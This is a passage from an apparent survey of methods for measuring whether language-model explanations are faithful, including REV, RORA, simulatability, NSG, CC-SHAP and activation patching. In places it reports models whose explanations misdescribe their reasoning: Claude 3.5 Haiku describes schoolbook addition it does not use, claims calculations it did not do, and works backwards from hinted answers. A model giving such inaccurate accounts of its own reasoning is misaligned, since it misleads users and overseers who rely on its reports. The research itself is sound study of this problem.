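LAS sorts explanations by whether they leak, but doesn't measure how much a leaking explanation adds. *REV* (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2022) compares each explanation with a "vacuous" one, which combines the question and the answer in a sentence. For the question "Where can personal mushrooms be kept fresh?" and the answer "refrigerator", the vacuous explanation is "Personal mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator."

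They train two evaluation models to predict the answer. One receives only the vacuous explanation *b*, and the other receives *b* together with the real explanation *r*. For an answer *y*, the score is:

REV = log *p*(*y* given *r* and *b*) − log *p*(*y* given *b*)

Suppose the first model gives the answer a probability of 0.60. If adding the real explanation raises this to 0.90, REV is log(0.90/0.60), or about 0.41 with natural logarithms. If the explanation adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.60, REV is zero. If the explanation supports a different answer and the probability falls to 0.30, REV is about −0.69.

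Human explanations averaged 1.39 on QuaRTz (questions about how one quantity affects another), 0.79 on ECQA, 0.24 on CoS-E and 0.08 on e-SNLI. Chen, Brahman and colleagues attribute the low e-SNLI score to formulaic explanations such as "A implies B". On CoS-E, explanations that T5 generated for the correct answers scored 0.41, higher than the human ones.

REV also ranked four sources of ECQA explanations in the same order as human raters, while LAS and the score of Wiegreffe and colleagues swapped two of them. But a high REV score doesn't mean the answer is right. On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3 answered 77% of the questions correctly and LaMDA, a Google model, 59%. Their chains of thought had similar average REV scores (0.92 and 0.99), and both models' scores were about the same for right and wrong answers.

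Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, found a flaw in REV's baseline. The vacuous explanation contains the answer, so the first evaluation model may already be almost certain of it, which leaves nothing for the real explanation to add. Their own method tries to make the evaluation model ignore leaked answers:

1. Train a small, simple model to predict the answer from the explanation alone, and use an attribution method to find the words it relies on. A model this simple is unlikely to follow the reasoning, so these words probably give the answer away.
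2. Have another model rewrite those words to suit each possible answer, leaving the rest of the explanation mostly unchanged.
3. Train the evaluation model on all the versions, with a penalty if it does not work equally well on each. Words that change with the supposed answer are then no help to it.

The RORA score is how much the explanation raises the log-probability of the answer, compared with a model that receives only the question.

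Jiang and colleagues tested it on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts. For a question about Chuck Norris and horses, the human-written explanation is that Norris is a person, that horses are bigger than people and that people can ride horses. A good metric should give this explanation the same score with or without "The answer is True" added to it, and should give that sentence alone a low score.

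| Explanation | RORA | REV | LAS | Gain in predicting the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.115 | −0.038 | 0.024 | 0.138 |
| Human, with the answer added | 0.119 | 0.145 | undefined | 0.406 |
| Question and answer restated | 0.043 | −0.005 | 0.131 | 0.376 |
| Answer only | 0.038 | 0.147 | undefined | 0.406 |

Only RORA behaves as it should. REV gives its highest score to the bare answer, and LAS is undefined in two rows because every explanation in them leaks the answer. RORA's item-level scores also correlated more strongly with human judgments of model-written explanations, at 0.36 compared with 0.05 for REV. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to REV, which did rank the human explanations above the restated and bare answers on ECQA, where each question has its own answer options.

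Neither method checks whether an explanation is true or faithful. In the StrategyQA experiment, Jiang and colleagues gave the models the answers to explain, so an explanation could score highly even if the model that wrote it would have answered differently.

### Predicting the answer to another question

Another way to deal with leakage is to have the observer predict the model's answer to a different question. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) calls this counterfactual simulatability. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", an observer should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. The observer has to apply the stated reason to a new case, so knowing the answer about eagles is not enough.

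In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca because Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was sensible and factually correct, but it would mislead a reader about how GPT-4 answers the related question.

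For each explanation on StrategyQA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated related questions, and three people judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied for each question. Precision is the share of implied answers that matched the model's actual answers. Generality measures how much the questions with an implied answer vary. For example, an explanation about what all people eat applies to more kinds of questions than one about what a particular group eats.

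Precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Explanations written before the answer were not clearly better than those written after it. Precision had almost no correlation (0.012) with how plausible people found the explanations, so training models to write explanations that people like may not make those explanations more precise.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues checked this test by making models explain an answer they had not chosen. Precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, which shows that the test can detect explanations that clearly don't fit the model.

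These figures don't show how much the explanations helped, because nobody made the same predictions without them. On yes-or-no questions, guessing is right about half the time. The judgments were also partly subjective. If an explanation compares the average lifespans of monkeys and humans, some people think it implies an answer about turtles and sharks, while others don't, because it gives no lifespan for turtles or sharks.

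Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, added the missing comparison between predictions made with and without an explanation. Their human participants saw a yes-or-no question, the answer of a "robot" (GPT-4) and a follow-up question. They predicted the robot's answer to the follow-up, rated their confidence and explained their guess, first without the robot's explanation and then with it. The study covered 50 starting questions with seven follow-ups each. The explanations made people's predictions more accurate.

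The explanations also made two language-model judges' predictions more accurate. Averaged over explainers and types of follow-up question, accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for the weaker judge and 15 for the stronger one. The stronger judge had less room to improve because it could already predict many answers without an explanation. On follow-ups that added background facts, it was right 62.7% of the time without one, compared with 40.5% for the weaker judge.

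A score of 40.5% on yes-or-no questions is worse than guessing, probably because the judges could decline to predict an answer. Part of the improvement may therefore arise because judges are more willing to guess once they have an explanation. The gains also varied with how the follow-up questions were made, and no type of question worked best in every setting.

### Normalized Simulatability Gain

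Mayne and colleagues designed Normalized Simulatability Gain (NSG) partly to avoid the vanishing signal problem that affects tests based on planted cues. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicts the second answer with and without the model's explanation of the first. NSG is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

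NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

An NSG of 100% means the explanations allow perfect prediction, zero means they don't help, and a negative score means they make predictions worse. For Gemma 3 4B, explanations raised the observers' accuracy from 70.37% to 81.19%. The gain is 10.82 points out of a possible 29.63, so NSG is 36.5%.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | Gain (points) | NSG (%) |
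|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.73 | 69.51 | 3.78 | 11.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71.98 | 79.49 | 7.51 | 26.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.00 | 81.38 | 7.38 | 28.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.50 | 82.05 | 9.55 | 34.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.37 | 81.19 | 10.82 | 36.5 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 has a slightly larger gain than Claude Opus 4.5 but a lower NSG, because the observers had more room to improve when predicting Haiku.

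The full study covers 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. In six datasets, the model makes a yes-or-no prediction about a real or realistic record, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave the company. Each pair uses two records from the dataset that differ in at most two features. The seventh dataset, Moral Machines, contains trolley problems in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one group or another. Five language models served as observers, and the scores are averages across all five.

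Explanations helped the observers predict every model, with NSG between 11.0% and 36.5%. Scores rose with size in the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend, and a model with only 4 billion parameters scored highest. Mayne and colleagues ran these experiments in January 2026, so the scores don't cover newer models, including the strongest ones available now.

Average NSG also varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% on a diabetes dataset but only 6.0% on Moral Machines, where some models' explanations made the observers less accurate. The effect was considerable for Gemma 3 12B, which scored −30.4%.

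For the Qwen 3 models, Mayne and colleagues also compared explanations written for the user with the models' chains of thought. The explanations were more useful to the observers, even though they averaged 135 words and the chains of thought averaged 722. Observers may find it harder to pick out the deciding factors in a long chain of thought.

### Misleading explanations

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation "highly misleading" if all five observers predict the wrong answer after reading it. The rate was around 5% to 15% and was highest for the smallest models. Some of these explanations may not have misled the observers, because the definition includes cases where they would have been wrong without the explanation.

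In one trolley problem, a car can continue into a barrier and kill the four men in the car, or swerve and kill four women who are crossing on a red signal. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both chose to continue, and both explained that a car should not actively swerve into people. An observer who believed this explanation would have predicted that the models would also continue when the men and women changed places. Instead, both models chose to swerve, so the men died in both versions.

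Each model answered each question only once, so a near-random choice could also produce such a reversal. In another trolley problem, GPT-5.2 explained that it was choosing arbitrarily because the two outcomes were equivalent. NSG cannot show whether that explanation was faithful, because checking it would require asking the model the same question many times.

In another example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned more than $50,000 a year, and explained that this was mainly because she was an executive. The explanation didn't mention race or marital status, but the model gave the opposite answer for a divorced Black woman with the same job, age and education.

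Cases like this were not typical. In the income dataset, highly misleading explanations were more common when education or occupation changed, but not when race, sex or age did. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the misleading explanations mostly gave a poor description of how the models used relevant facts, and did not systematically hide social bias.

### Explanations written by other models

Any sensible explanation might help an observer predict a model's behavior, whichever model wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. They also excluded observers from the family of the model that wrote the explanation. The table gives the average NSG for the top three models in each family.

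| Family | Own explanation (%) | Another model's explanation (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |

In every family, a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its answers than another model's explanations, and the differences were statistically significant. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 stressed her short time at the company, while Sonnet stressed her low pay for her age and education. For a similar employee with longer service and a higher degree, GPT-5.2 changed its answer and Sonnet did not. All five observers predicted each model's answer about the second employee correctly from its own explanation and incorrectly from the other model's.

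Mayne and colleagues take the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. But explanations from other models provided about 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of the measured gain comes from information that another capable model could supply without access to the first model's workings.

The remaining difference could arise even if the model doesn't observe its own decision. A model that generally treats short service as a warning sign may do so both when it answers the question and when it writes the explanation. The explanation would then be informative because it reflects the same tendency that produced the answer, which is useful to an observer but weaker than introspection.

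### Dependence on the observer and the questions

A simulatability score depends on the observer as well as the explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* argues that language models acting as observers can make their predictions without using the explanations. Comparing predictions with and without the explanation partly solves this problem, but how much the explanation helps still depends on what the observer can work out alone.

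NSG depends on which observer makes the predictions. Among Mayne and colleagues' five observers, Qwen3-32B's accuracy rose from 65.0% to 76.9% with explanations, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 79.4% to 84.2%. NSG was therefore about 34% for Qwen3-32B and 23% for Gemini 3 Flash, although the explanations were much the same. But the observers ranked the 18 models similarly, with an agreement of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves.

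The observers also tended to expect the model's answer to change too often. When a model gave the same answer to both questions, they wrongly predicted a different one 17% to 39% of the time without an explanation and 12% to 20% of the time with one. Some of the gain therefore comes from correcting this tendency.

The choice of questions matters at least as much. If the second question is too different from the first, the observer has to know facts that the explanation doesn't contain. In an example from Chen, Zhong and colleagues, a model compares the weights of a hummingbird and a pea. To predict its answer about a pea and a dollar bill, the observer needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill. When Mayne and colleagues tested Qwen3-32B, NSG fell steadily as they allowed more features to differ between the questions.

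Mayne and colleagues use real records to avoid impossible cases, which limits their main results to tabular data. They also tried the method on written questions about social stereotypes, using a language model to make the changes. NSG was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with 35.6% and 34.9% in the main study. These low scores resemble the Moral Machines results, so the sensitive subject may explain them better than the change from tables to text.

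All the main tasks have only two possible answers. Predictions of a whole summary or essay are much harder to score, because many different texts could be consistent with the same explanation. Limpijankit and colleagues (2025) extended counterfactual simulatability to such tasks. According to *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, they found that explanations helped more with tasks that depended on skill than with those that depended on knowledge.

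Some prediction errors are also unavoidable, because a model may give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that an observer who always predicted a model's most common answer would achieve the best possible NSG, 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. Randomness therefore accounts for only part of the gap between the models' actual scores and 100%.

The study provides less evidence about free text in particular. The models are prompted to list the most important factors as well as write an explanation, and the example prompt for the observers contains both. Such a list is close to a highlight of the record, and the main results don't separate the list's contribution from the explanation's.

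### Prediction without a mechanism

An explanation can help people predict a model's behaviour without describing how the model works. Suppose a model uses age to predict which employees will leave, but its explanation says it uses time at the company. If young employees in the data also tend to be new, people who rely on the explanation will usually predict the model's output correctly. Changing age alone would show that the model relies on it, but related features often change together in natural records.

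Chen, Zhong and colleagues treat simulatability as a special case of faithfulness, in which a person must be able to use the explanation. They point out that a complete list of a model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to an observer. Mayne and colleagues likewise define a faithful explanation as one that helps an observer predict the model's behavior on related inputs. This definition is sensible for a doctor who wants to know what a model will predict for the next patient, but less suitable for a developer who needs to find the cause of an error inside the model.

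It is also an average over cases where the models had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. Mayne and colleagues leave open whether a model's explanations would still be predictive if it were trying to conceal how it decides.

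## Looking inside the model, and comparing the tests with one another

Researchers need evidence about what happens between the input and the answer to tell whether an explanation correctly describes how a model works or is only useful for predicting its answers. Some researchers trace which words or internal states the answer and the explanation depend on. Others check the tests by running several on the same models or by building cases where they already know which explanation is faithful.

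### Adding noise until the model breaks

Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two checks for joint models, which write the answer and the explanation in a single output. For both checks, they assumed that if the two come from the same process, whatever disrupts one should also disrupt the other.

One check adds random noise to the numbers that represent each input word inside the model. Low noise should leave both the answer and the explanation largely intact, and high noise should badly degrade both. The model fails if any noise level badly degrades one but not the other. Wiegreffe and colleagues judged the explanations by how much they improved a reader model's accuracy, as in their comparison of joint models with pipelines.

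T5-Base passed the test. On the hamburger question, it kept answering "have fun" with a sensible explanation up to a noise variance of 15. At 20 it produced fragments of the question and "a hamburger is a hamburger", and at 30 it repeated "a indigestion". Across CoS-E v1.0, accuracy fell most steeply between 15 and 20, and the explanations were least useful at 20. The other two datasets gave similar results.

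This test is easy to pass, because at a variance of 20 the model can no longer write a normal sentence and would probably fail at any other task too. Moderate noise would be more informative if it changed some answers while the model could still write fluently. But the results are averages over a dataset, so they don't show whether the explanations changed on the same questions as the answers.

### Whether both depend on the same words

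The other check looks for input words that matter to both outputs:

1. Use gradients to score how strongly each input word influences the answer, and separately how strongly it influences the explanation.
2. Mask the 10%, 20% or 30% of words that matter most to the explanation, retrain the model, and see whether its answers get worse than they do when random words are masked.
3. Mask the words that matter most to the answer, and do the same for the explanations.

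On all three datasets, masking the input words that mattered to the answer harmed the explanation, and vice versa, more than masking random words did. On CoS-E v1.0, masking the words that mattered to the explanation harmed the answer less than masking those that mattered to the answer itself, so the two sets of words overlapped only partly.

Wiegreffe and colleagues call both properties necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A model might answer "neutral" only because of the word "friends" and explain that the premise doesn't say the people are friends. It would pass this check because its answer and its explanation would both depend on that word.

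### CC-SHAP, step by step

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, turned the same idea into a score for a single explanation, with no retraining. Their measure, CC-SHAP, builds on an attribution method called SHAP and has four steps:

1. Measure each input word's contribution to the answer. Reveal the input words one at a time and record how much the answer's probability changes when each word appears, then average over all possible orders. The result is the word's Shapley value.
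2. Divide each contribution by the sum of all the contributions, ignoring minus signs in that sum. This turns contributions into shares.
3. Calculate the shares in the same way for every word of the explanation, and average them.
4. Compare the answer's shares with the explanation's shares by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they have the same proportions and −1 if they are exact opposites.

In symbols, if *a* and *e* are an input word's shares in the answer and the explanation, then:

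CC-SHAP = sum of (*a* × *e*) / [√(sum of *a*²) × √(sum of *e*²)]

In an invented example, a model gives the review "Slow but wonderful" a 0.80 probability of being positive, compared with 0.50 when all three words are hidden. The words' Shapley values always add up to this difference, 0.30. Here they are −0.10 for "slow", 0.10 for "but" and 0.30 for "wonderful". Their absolute values sum to 0.50, and dividing each Shapley value by that sum gives shares of −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The model then explains its answer in two words, "high praise".

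| Output | "slow" | "but" | "wonderful" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer: "positive" | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Explanation: "high" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Explanation: "praise" | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Explanation, average | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 |

The top of the formula is (−0.2 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.2) + (0.6 × 0.7) = 0.44. The bottom is √0.44 × √0.54, or about 0.49, so CC-SHAP is 0.90. If the explanation were instead "relaxed pace", with average shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the score would drop to −0.08, because that explanation depends mainly on a word that counted against the answer.

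The score does not depend on what the explanation means, so "faint praise" would score the same 0.90 as "high praise" if it drew on the three input words in the same proportions. An accurate explanation can also score low. If a model explains why it rejected "indigestion" in the hamburger question, the explanation will depend on that option far more than the answer did.

The calculation is also approximate. The number of word combinations doubles with each extra word, so Parcalabescu and Frank sample roughly twice as many combinations as there are words. This takes about four minutes per example. But CC-SHAP's results changed very little when they repeated the test, while the results of other tests varied a lot between runs because the model wrote a different explanation each time.

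### The same models under different tests

Before this work, researchers had mostly tried each test on different models and data. Parcalabescu and Frank ran CC-SHAP and the earlier tests on the same 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the percentage of e-SNLI explanations that counted as faithful under each earlier test, for four of the models.

| Test | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 7B chat | Falcon 7B | GPT-2 |
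|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a word and look for it in the explanation | 65 | 52 | 12 | 58 |
| Plant a hint | 1 | 38 | 1 | 100 |
| Cut the chain of thought short | 53 | 27 | 1 | 0 |
| Replace the chain with dots | 57 | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| Add a mistake to the chain | 58 | 18 | 5 | 0 |
| Paraphrase the chain | 47 | 71 | 99 | 100 |

Llama 2 7B's measured faithfulness ranges from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some of this spread is reasonable, because the word-insertion test examines explanations written after the answer, while the others examine chains of thought. But results from the chain-of-thought tests alone range from 1% to 58%.

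GPT-2's scores show the problem with these tests most clearly. It was right on 37% of these items, barely better than guessing, and its answers mostly didn't change after the edits. An explanation counts as faithful if the answer stays the same after a hint or a paraphrase, but as unfaithful if the answer stays the same when the chain of thought is missing or corrupted. GPT-2 therefore scores 100% on two tests and 0% on three for the same lack of response. Its CC-SHAP scores were 0.05 for explanations written after the answer and 0.00 for chains of thought.

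The tests can rank the same two models differently. On CC-SHAP, Llama 2 7B scored −0.11 for explanations written after the answer and its chat version scored 0.13, but the chat version did worse on four of the six tests in the table. Parcalabescu and Frank found that chat models were generally more self-consistent than base models, with no clear relation to model size, but someone using only one or two of these tests could have reached a different conclusion.

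### Self-consistency or faithfulness

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency and not faithfulness. The tests compare a model's outputs under different conditions, and those outputs can agree for many reasons. A model might pass even if it produces its answers and explanations with entirely separate parameters, or contradict itself even if it uses the same parameters for both. They add that looking inside the model wouldn't be enough to establish faithfulness, because nobody has worked out how much the processes that produce the answer and the explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful.

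Siegel and colleagues reply to this in an appendix to *The Probabilities Also Matter*. They argue that if changing an input shifts the model's probabilities, the model's reasoning depends on that input in that context, and a tester can then check whether the explanation reflects the dependence. They also point out that internal evidence can mislead. One well-known method used a model's internal activity to detect answers that the model "knows" are false, but later work found that it often picked up features unrelated to knowledge. Siegel and colleagues expect reliable measurement to need both kinds of test.

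The reply is convincing when an explanation fails the test. The experiment showed that "greyish" changed Qwen's answer about the man sweeping the ground, and the explanation didn't mention the word. That seems to be more than an inconsistency between outputs. The reply is much less convincing when an explanation passes, because an explanation can mention "greyish" and still misdescribe its effect.

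Parcalabescu and Frank's argument also applies better to some tests than others. Inserting a word and measuring the shift in the answer identifies a real influence on the model, whereas rebuilding an input from the explanation shows only that the stated reason could lead to the same answer.

I also question their claim that self-consistency is necessary. GPT-5.2 explained one of its trolley-problem choices by saying the choice was arbitrary. If that was true, the model could give the opposite answer next time and the explanation would still be accurate.

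### Copying internal states between runs

A more direct way to compare the causes of an answer and an explanation is activation patching, which copies part of a model's internal state from one run into another. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use it as follows:

1. Run the model on the original input and save its internal state at every word and every layer.
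2. Replace a few words so that the correct answer changes, and run the model again.
3. Repeat the second run, but copy in the saved state for one word at one layer. Record how far this restores the probability of the original answer.
4. Do this for every word and layer, which gives a grid of scores for the answer. Make a second grid for the explanation.
5. Compare the two grids by cosine similarity.

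In one of their e-SNLI examples, two girls are hanging tinsel in a room with blue curtains, and the question is whether they are in a room with red curtains. Changing "blue" to "red" changes the correct answer from "no" to "yes".

Yeo and colleagues prefer this to CC-SHAP partly because SHAP hides arbitrary combinations of words, which creates unnatural inputs. To compare the two methods, they used ComVE statements in which a few words determine whether the statement fits common sense. Activation patching gave those words more importance than the rest of the statement in nearly 95% of cases. For the sensible versions, SHAP did so in 12%. The comparison favours patching, though, because patching starts by changing those words and then measures what restores the original output.

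The table shows results for Gemma 2 models on CoS-E, with all scores multiplied by 100.

| Model | Word insertion | CC-SHAP | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 14 | 62 | 13 |
| 2B chat | 57 | 74 | 25 |
| 9B | 20 | 35 | 18 |
| 9B chat | 57 | 89 | 39 |
| 27B | 20 | 40 | 34 |
| 27B chat | 59 | 15 | 37 |

The largest chat model has the lowest CC-SHAP score and the second-highest patching score. Both methods compare the causes of the answer with the causes of the explanation, so tests that look more closely at the model's internals still disagree. The chat models' lead on word insertion is partly an artefact, because this version of the test counts an explanation as faithful whenever the inserted word does not change the answer. This happened in 10% to 70% of cases for the chat models.

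The curtain example shows a more basic problem, which is that the score doesn't measure whether an explanation's content is right. One model correctly answered "no" and explained that the sentence gives information about the girls and the tree, "not about the curtains' color". That is false, since the sentence says the curtains are blue. The explanation still scored 0.74, while another model's muddled explanation, which did mention the blue curtains, scored 0.14. The first model may have overlooked the colour, in which case its explanation could be faithful despite being false. The score can't show whether this happened, because it only measures where the explanation came from.

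The method also needs replacement words with the same number of tokens as the originals, and it reveals nothing about words before the replacement. Yeo and colleagues left out e-SNLI's neutral pairs, where free text has its clearest advantage over highlights, because these pairs had no suitable annotated words to replace.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

Researchers can check what an explanation claims by studying individual mechanisms in the model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) summarises research that identified internal features (patterns of activity that stand for concepts) and traced how they affect one another. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) report the full results, which concern Claude 3.5 Haiku, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

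When the model adds 36 and 59, one path through the network estimates the sum while another works out the last digit. Together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model describes the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, writing down the 5 and carrying the 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from people's explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing it.

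This explanation would probably pass most of the tests discussed so far. A teacher would accept it. A reader could use it to predict the model's answers to other sums, provided the model adds correctly. If a tester changed 36 to 37, the new explanation would mention 37. It would probably also pass the input-word checks, because the answer and the explanation depend on the same two numbers. Only evidence about how the model calculated the answer shows that the explanation is wrong.

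Evidence from inside the model can also support an explanation. When the model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the researchers found features for Texas at an intermediate step. They replaced these with features for California, and the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. If the model had explained that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas, this experiment would have been good evidence that the explanation was faithful.

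The researchers also examined the model's written reasoning. When the model worked on a problem that required the square root of 0.64, they found features for the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64. On a problem that required the cosine of a large number, the model wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no trace of one. If given a hint about the answer, the model sometimes worked backwards and wrote steps that led to the hinted number.

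The missing cosine calculation is weaker evidence than the addition result, because Anthropic says the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts. Some of what it does capture may be an artefact of the tools. At the time, a person needed several hours to understand the computation the method revealed for a prompt of a few dozen words. These case studies cover one 2024 model and don't measure how often its explanations, or those of current models, are wrong.

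Sun describes newer work that compares chains of thought with internal features, directions that represent concepts, and circuits. Sun similarly objects that a match with a few chosen signals may cover only part of the computation, and that the result depends on the researcher choosing the right ones.

### Tests with known answers

When two tests disagree, it is hard to say which is right, because there is no independent record of the model's reasoning. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) create cases where they should know the answer. They change what a model treats as true, using two different methods that lead to the same output.

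For example, they ask "Is Rihanna a singer?" One altered model has the information that she is a researcher, and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer "no". The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is then faithful for the first model and unfaithful for the second. For the first model, a good test should score this explanation higher than "Rihanna is a lawyer".

A test's diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it does this. A test that scores explanations at random would get 0.5. The table gives results for Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on two of the four tasks, simple fact-checking and answering questions that need several facts.

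| Test | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Several facts, Qwen | Several facts, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *After the answer* | | | | |
| CC-SHAP | 0.554 | 0.540 | 0.475 | 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.005 | 0.020 |
| Word insertion | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| *Chain of thought* | | | | |
| Cutting short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.490 | 0.465 |
| Dots | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.515 | 0.470 |
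| Adding a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.440 | 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.510 | 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.490 | 0.540 |

Replacing the chain with dots was the best test for Qwen on one task, picking out the faithful explanation 82.4% of the time. For Gemma on the same task, it did so only 28.0% of the time, so it usually picked the wrong explanation. On questions that need several facts, no test was significantly better than chance. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test overall. It scored above 0.5 in all eight combinations of model and task, significantly so in five, but never above 0.61.

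The zeros look worse than they are because the formula counts a tie as a loss. A test that only returns "faithful" or "unfaithful" will often give both explanations the same verdict. Word insertion never rated the right explanation higher, and may have tied every time. If ties counted as half a win, a test that always tied would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

Ties also explain much of the gap that Zaman and Srivastava found between yes-or-no tests and versions that use probabilities. With Qwen on fact-checking, the dots test rose from 0.008 to 0.824 when they measured the change in probability instead of checking whether the answer flipped. Finer scores are still an advantage because they can rank explanations that a yes-or-no test leaves tied.

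These results are reliable only to the extent that the alterations worked. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava changed the models' information through the prompt, then checked whether each altered model predicted its own explanation better than the other one. It did almost every time for fact-checking, but less than half the time for a third task, analogies between cities and countries. The supposedly faithful explanation may often have been the wrong one on that task, so the analogy scores are weak evidence about the tests. CC-SHAP's scores for analogy explanations written after the answer were 0.345 for Qwen and 0.898 for Gemma.

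The researchers also wrote the explanations themselves so that each one mentioned the altered fact. When Qwen wrote its own, it often left the fact out, and the tests generally did worse. Larger Qwen models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, showed no consistent improvement.

Sun reviews two other ways to get known answers. Some researchers have had experts label chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Others have built tasks in which a model's output reveals which intermediate steps it must have carried out. Both checks are useful, but nobody knows how well their results carry over to ordinary questions.

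Sun and colleagues took a different approach, called FaithMATE. They trained models to do better on one test of chain-of-thought faithfulness and checked whether results on other tests improved too. If all the tests measured the same property, improving on one should improve results on the others. But gains on one test that edits the chain did not consistently carry over to other tests that edit the chain. Tests that edit the chain and tests that make the model unlearn a reasoning step were related, but gains transferred unevenly between them.

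Sun cites a 2026 study by Mitsuhashi and colleagues, which found that making a model unlearn irrelevant or shuffled text can also change the scores substantially. If a model's answer changes after it unlearns a reasoning step, the cause may therefore be damage to the model rather than the loss of that step.

### The assumptions behind the tests

The disagreements are easier to understand given what the tests take for granted. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, the opinion paper by Jacovi and Goldberg discussed earlier, found three assumptions behind the methods in use by 2020:

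1. **The model assumption.** Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. This is the basis for checking whether someone can reproduce a model's decisions from its explanations.
2. **The prediction assumption.** A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On this view, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives very different explanations for nearly identical inputs and outputs.
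3. **The linearity assumption.** Some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Deletion tests rely on this.

Jacovi and Goldberg were describing common practice, and they say they do not necessarily endorse the third assumption. The first assumption is false if taken literally. A program that carries digits gives the same sums as a model that combines a rough estimate with a last digit, and the altered models in the Rihanna example give the same answer for different reasons.

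Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that language models violate all three assumptions. Running the same prompt twice on the same model can produce different answers and explanations, which complicates the first assumption. Removing a comma can change an answer, so inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model, which undermines the second. The third fails when a model ignores the input and relies on what it learned in training. For example, some models still predict a sentiment after a tester removes every word that expresses one.

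Altered inputs can also make a model refuse to answer, and synthetic inputs may contain patterns that it can exploit. Herrewijnen and colleagues also doubt that a model has any access to the process that produced its answer, since it generates the explanation in the same way as any other text. They conclude that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. They want researchers to evaluate "actionability" as well, meaning how much an explanation helps people make better decisions and act on them. For example, an experiment could measure whether doctors make fewer harmful errors with a model's explanations than without them. The paper proposes this as a research agenda but does not test it.

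These problems are good reasons to improve the tests, but most have practical remedies. A tester can deal with randomness by asking each question many times, as Matton and colleagues did, or by comparing probabilities. The word-insertion test is designed to detect sensitivity to small changes. If removing a comma changes a diagnosis, the model's answer depends on the comma, and an explanation that mentions only the symptoms leaves out something important. The tester doesn't need to assume that similar inputs lead to similar reasoning, because the test measures the effect of the change.

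Herrewijnen and colleagues also set aside simulatability because they consider it based on faithfulness and plausibility. This leaves out some of the most relevant evidence. Mayne and colleagues measured how much explanations help an observer predict a model, without assuming that each part of the input contributes independently. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than those of other models, which suggests that they carry at least some information specific to that model.

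A usefulness measure can't fill the gap, because unfaithful explanations can be useful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a hypothetical system that highlights random ordinary words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve. Yet every highlight would misrepresent what the system relied on.

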